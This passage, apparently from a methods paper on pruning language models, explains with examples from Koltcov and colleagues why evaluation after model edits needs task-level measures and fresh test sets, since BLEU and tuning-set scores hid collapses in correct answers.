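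The last requirement matters most when someone has tuned the edit to a score. After the random 5% pruning, BLEU on second-order equations fell only from 0.461 to 0.436, so BLEU alone would not have revealed the collapse in correct solutions. Similarly, one run on the emotion task removed 55% of the neurons and stayed within its limit on the 350 comments used for tuning, where Koltcov and colleagues scored the category to which the model gave the highest probability. But when the pruned model wrote answers to new comments, it named a category only 7% of the time, down from 39%.

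The measure also needs new examples, because an editor who tries many versions will tend to keep one that did well on the tuning set by chance. Koltcov and colleagues took eight final versions from the equation tasks, all of which had met their limits during tuning, and tested them on two new sets of problems. Three failed on the first set and two on the second, and every version that failed had passed during tuning by less than one problem.
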